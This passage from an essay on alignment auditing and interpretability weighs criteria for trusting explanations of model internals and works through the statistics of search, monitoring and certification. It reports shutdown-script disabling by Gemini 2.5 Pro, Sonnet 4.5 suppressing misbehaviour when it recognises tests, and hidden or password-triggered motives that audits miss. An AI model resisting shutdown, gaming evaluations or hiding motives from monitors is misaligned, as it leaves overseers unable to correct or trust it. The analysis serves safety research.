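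Missed problems are even harder to count, because auditors can't report what they overlooked. Anthropic found the first three cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 of its own transcripts, but that search missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found nothing else as severe. A search like this can find a model that attacked a website, but not one that behaved well because it recognized a test.

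Outside review could reduce the selection problem. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. An outside investigator with similar access to a whole audit could count the NLA leads that produced no finding as well as those that Anthropic confirmed.

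## Which criterion should decide in an audit

Anthropic's auditors generally waited for a second kind of evidence before they fully trusted a finding from activations. Other researchers have proposed more general rules for judging explanations, but they disagree about how much weight to give simplicity, success on practical tasks, and accuracy about the mechanism.

### Weighing several virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid only if it is about the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, traces a chain of causes from input to behavior, and makes predictions that could turn out wrong. They then compare valid explanations by their virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take twelve virtues from the philosophy of science and consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important.

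A fruitful explanation predicts data that nobody had when they came up with it, including data that someone collects in order to refute it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. Formally, it is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $P(x \mid E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. With both terms in bits, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. An explanation is therefore hard to vary when no small edit would shorten the combined description of the explanation and its errors.

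This gives auditors a way to judge assumptions added to explain a failed test. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model flatters users to please its graders, but the model flatters just as much when the prompt rules out any grading. The auditor could keep the theory by adding that the model doesn't believe the prompt. That assumption accounts for the failed test, but it makes the explanation longer, so it should also help predict other results. If it doesn't, the auditor should probably drop the theory.

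Ayonrinde and Jaburi find weaknesses in most current methods. Some SAE features hardly affect the network's output, so changing their strengths would barely affect the explanation's predictions. Circuit studies identify causes, but researchers usually explain each task separately and don't look for parts that many tasks share. Compact proofs do well because they measure accuracy and simplicity directly, and they generally need a causal account to certify anything useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call them a gold standard but acknowledge that nobody knows how to scale them to much larger models.

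The main objection to relying on simplicity is that it can favor an explanation that leaves out a rare hidden rule. Adding the rule lowers the explanation's score if stating it takes more bits than listing the known exceptions. "The model behaves normally" can therefore be hard to vary and still omit the one fact an auditor needs. Fruitfulness would count against this explanation, but only after somebody found the trigger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that virtues can conflict and suggest looking for the best available trade-offs, but they don't say how much simplicity an auditor should give up to cover a possible danger.

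### Judging tools by practical results

Samuel Marks, who ran the original auditing game, argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025) that researchers should test an insight by using it to solve a problem that nobody else can solve. The goal can't refer to interpretability, so making a model more honest would count but finding the circuit for a behavior wouldn't. The new method also has to beat ordinary methods that use the same data and access.

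Marks worries that insights may be illusory. For example, saliency maps are supposed to show which parts of an image determined a network's classification. They looked convincing until Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with random weights produced equally convincing maps. Researchers now know to run this check, but new kinds of claims may need checks that nobody has thought of. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, whatever is wrong with it.

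One of Marks's own projects shows why the comparison with ordinary methods matters. Marks and colleagues wanted to build a classifier that identifies people's professions without relying on gender, using biographies in which profession and gender were perfectly correlated. They found units inside a language model that seemed related to gender and switched them off. Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well, so the original result, though real, was weaker evidence for the method than it had seemed.

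Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains that it improved fidelity at a given sparsity but couldn't tell what this would allow anyone to do. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In a position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues propose the related standard of judging interpretability by the concrete decisions it makes possible outside the field.

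Task scores can mislead too. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a response on LessWrong, supports the team's approach but warns that the more researchers optimize a test, the further it is likely to drift from their real goal.

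Auditing games are vulnerable to this problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tests its investigator agent on the same game used to develop it. The paper reports precautions against overfitting but acknowledges that the results may be unrepresentative.

A task score also describes a tool's average performance. It can justify using the tool, but it can't show whether the tool's explanation of a particular model is true.

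### Truth about the mechanism

The best argument for putting faithfulness first is that auditors care about situations they haven't tested. A benchmark score covers only the cases in the benchmark, but auditors can use a true account of the mechanism to predict what happens elsewhere. Anyone who knew that the lie detector responds to explicit admissions could predict that it would miss a liar who makes none, however high its score.

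Šekrst and Geld apply this standard to NLAs when they ask researchers to test claims about what an activation does by changing it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a blog post, goes further, arguing that researchers who pursue both task scores and understanding end up neglecting understanding, and that NLAs serve neither aim. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for.

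However, a faithful account of a whole model may be impractical. ARC cannot yet fully explain a network with 432 parameters. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, no longer sees a way to deeply and reliably understand what AI systems are thinking, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. If auditors had to wait for such an account, they couldn't audit any current language model.

Auditors can demand faithfulness for the claim a decision depends on. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior on its existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need to understand the whole model to learn that the 0% rate was too low.

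The DeepMind team uses this case as a model example of pragmatic research. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited it as an example of a simple method that worked better than complex ones. The case also tests the causal claim that something the model represented was reducing its misbehavior. The two positions are therefore closer than they sound, at least when the practical task is to predict what an intervention will do. However, subtracting any direction might disturb the model enough to make it misbehave. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would help rule this out.

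### Searching for hypotheses

An audit involves several jobs, and a tool that is good enough for one may be useless for another. When auditors search for hypotheses, a tool can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as long as they can easily check its leads.

Take a success rate of 13% per run, which Anthropic's investigator agent achieved in the 2025 auditing game. If runs were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would find the problem is

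$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{20} \approx 0.94$$

The auditor would expect two or three correct reports and about 17 wrong ones. If each report takes an hour to check, the whole set takes two or three working days, which is reasonable for finding a dangerous motive before release. If each takes a week, the tool is probably impractical. A search tool should therefore be judged by how much checking it takes to find one real problem, which here is about eight reports.

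Repeated runs on one model are not independent, because they use the same tools and usually an agent with the same tendencies. Anthropic's agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Combining the findings of many parallel agents raised the success rate to 42%, but just four independent runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Some of the shortfall may be because the system that combined the findings failed to recognize a correct one. Even so, an auditor would probably gain more by varying the agent, tool or layer than by repeating the same run.

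Readability matters a great deal here because someone has to go through all these leads. The leads should also include ideas the auditor wouldn't have had otherwise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues value NLAs for this reason, since auditors often start with only a vague idea of why a model did something and can't turn it into a precise question. The DeepMind team and the researchers who defend SAEs as a tool for discovery both find SAEs useful for turning up the unexpected. For a known target, the DeepMind team recommends building a dataset. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks argues that standard machine learning methods are better for problems that are easy to detect from behavior. Tools that read activations should therefore be most valuable where problems are hard to detect from behavior.

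### Confirming a hypothesis

Once an auditor has a specific hypothesis, the standard has to change to whether it passes tests whose results would probably be different if it were false. Suppose a hypothesis has a 13% chance of being right, and a test comes out positive 90% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. One positive result raises the chance to 31%, and three independent positive results raise it to 80%. Rereading the original explanation does not raise it, however clear the explanation is.

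The best test of an explanation may be to change the prompt and observe the model's behavior, without examining activations. The DeepMind team studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority, though the behavior looked like self-preservation. When the researchers changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

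The written reasoning only suggested the answer. Changing the prompt gave much better evidence, because a model with a goal of avoiding shutdown would probably have kept resisting. This test was possible because the behavior was easy to reproduce. If a model has a belief that it neither writes down nor clearly acts on, auditors may have to change its activations, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

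### Watching live traffic

A monitor for live traffic must use little enough compute to run all the time and must raise few false alarms. Suppose ten out of a million conversations a day contain misbehavior. A monitor that catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. If it flags only 0.01% of the harmless ones, it produces about 100, which a small team could review.

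The monitor doesn't have to be readable to do this, so a probe that outputs a single number may be enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLAs take too much compute to run on every token while a model is being trained, but that probes or SAEs might scale. Compute also limits the use of NLAs on live traffic. If a million conversations average 1,000 tokens each, describing every activation would take about 500 billion tokens of NLA output. Describing 50 activations in each of 100 flagged conversations would take 2.5 million.

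A sensible audit would therefore use a probe to choose conversations and an NLA to help people review them. Reviewers never see the conversations the probe doesn't select, so the probe's detection rate limits what the audit can find. The audit is also a poor way to discover new kinds of misconduct, because someone has to choose in advance what the probe detects.

### What a clean audit is worth

Certifying that nothing is wrong is the hardest job. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden motive, and that the tool from the search example finds it in 13% of runs and never accuses a harmless model. After one run that finds nothing, the chance that the model has such a motive is

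$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.87}{0.1 \times 0.87 + 0.9} \approx 0.088$$

The clean run lowers the chance only from 10% to 8.8%, so the tool gives almost no assurance, though it could be very useful for search.

Twenty clean runs would lower the chance of a hidden motive to about 0.7% if the runs were independent, but assuming independence is even riskier here. Suppose the tool has a 26% chance per run of finding a motive if it belongs to one half of all hidden motives, and can never find the other half, perhaps because the model stores them at a layer the tool doesn't read. Its average success rate is still 13%, but twenty clean runs now leave the chance of a hidden motive at about 5.3%. Further runs hardly lower it, because they can't rule out the motives the tool can't find.

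An auditor who wants to certify a model therefore needs to know how well the audit detects the problems it is most likely to miss. Treutlein and colleagues provide some of this information for Anthropic's audits, which caught all three overt saboteurs in their test. But an audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would catch all three about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that an audit misses fewer than 5% of them, researchers would need 59 successes in a row.

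Even after 59 successes with open sabotage, auditors would have learned little about models that hide what they are doing, like those in the sandbagging game. A compact proof would be better evidence because it covers every input in a defined set, including untested ones. Until such proofs work for large models, auditors can honestly certify only that they would probably have found certain kinds of problem.

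Official guidance doesn't settle how much evidence from a model's internals is enough. A 2021 report on explainable AI by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes explanations that their audience can understand from explanations that correctly reflect how a system works. It notes that the two can conflict but sets no minimum score for either. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for rigorous evaluations from developers of the most advanced models, but doesn't specify how faithful an SAE or a probe must be before an evaluator can rely on it.

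### When a criterion becomes a training target

A score becomes less informative once someone trains a tool to improve it. This happened with the early NLAs whose text became garbled and with the verbalizer that learned to rearrange its sentences for Dingeto's reward. Developers should therefore judge a tool partly by tests not used in its training.

Training the audited model against the tool is more dangerous than using the tool to discard models. Suppose 10 out of 100 models misbehave, and the tool flags nine of them and no harmless models. If the developer discards those nine, one of the remaining 91 models misbehaves, or about 1.1%. Suppose the developer instead trains the nine until the tool no longer flags them, and this removes the misbehavior half the time and hides it the other half. On average, 5.5 of the 100 models still misbehave, and all 100 pass the audit.

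The result for Sonnet 4.5 shows that a perfect score can be very misleading. The tool seems to have worked better in the second case only because that case ends with no warnings. The model had become better at recognizing tests, but that doesn't mean Anthropic had trained it against those tests.

Developers can reduce the danger by using a warning to find the cause of a problem, as Anthropic's researchers did with Opus 4.6's Russian replies. Removing faulty training examples is safer than training the model until the NLA stops mentioning Russian. But a developer who keeps making changes until an audit finds no problems is still selecting for models that pass it. At least one tool should therefore stay out of development so that auditors can use it for the final check.

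Developers can also train a model to be easier to read, as Dingeto's RECAP does. This is less worrying than penalizing warnings because it rewards the model for keeping chosen information visible.

### Using description length to break ties

Description length can still help an auditor choose between two explanations that have passed the same tests. If they make the same predictions about everything the auditor cares about, the shorter one takes less work to use and usually makes fewer claims that could be false.

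If two explanations make different predictions, the auditor should test the difference first. Suppose one explanation is that a model flatters users who mention their profession, and another is that it flatters users who sound confident. Both fit a set of conversations in which the users who mentioned their profession were also the ones who sounded confident. A few prompts from a hesitant user who says they are a doctor and from a confident user who mentions no profession could distinguish the explanations, whereas comparing their lengths would not show which is right.

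When no practical test can distinguish two explanations, length is a reasonable way to decide which one to investigate first, provided the length includes the definitions of any labels and the map that connects the explanation to the network. But it is a bad way to decide whether to release a model, because choosing the shorter explanation always favors leaving out a password-triggered rule that no test has activated.

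The auditor should instead consider how much harm being wrong would do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a rule exists, and the harm it would do would cost 1,000 times as much as another week of testing. The expected cost of the harm is then ten times the cost of that week, so the extra testing is worthwhile if, assuming the rule exists, it has more than a one in ten chance of finding it and preventing the harm.
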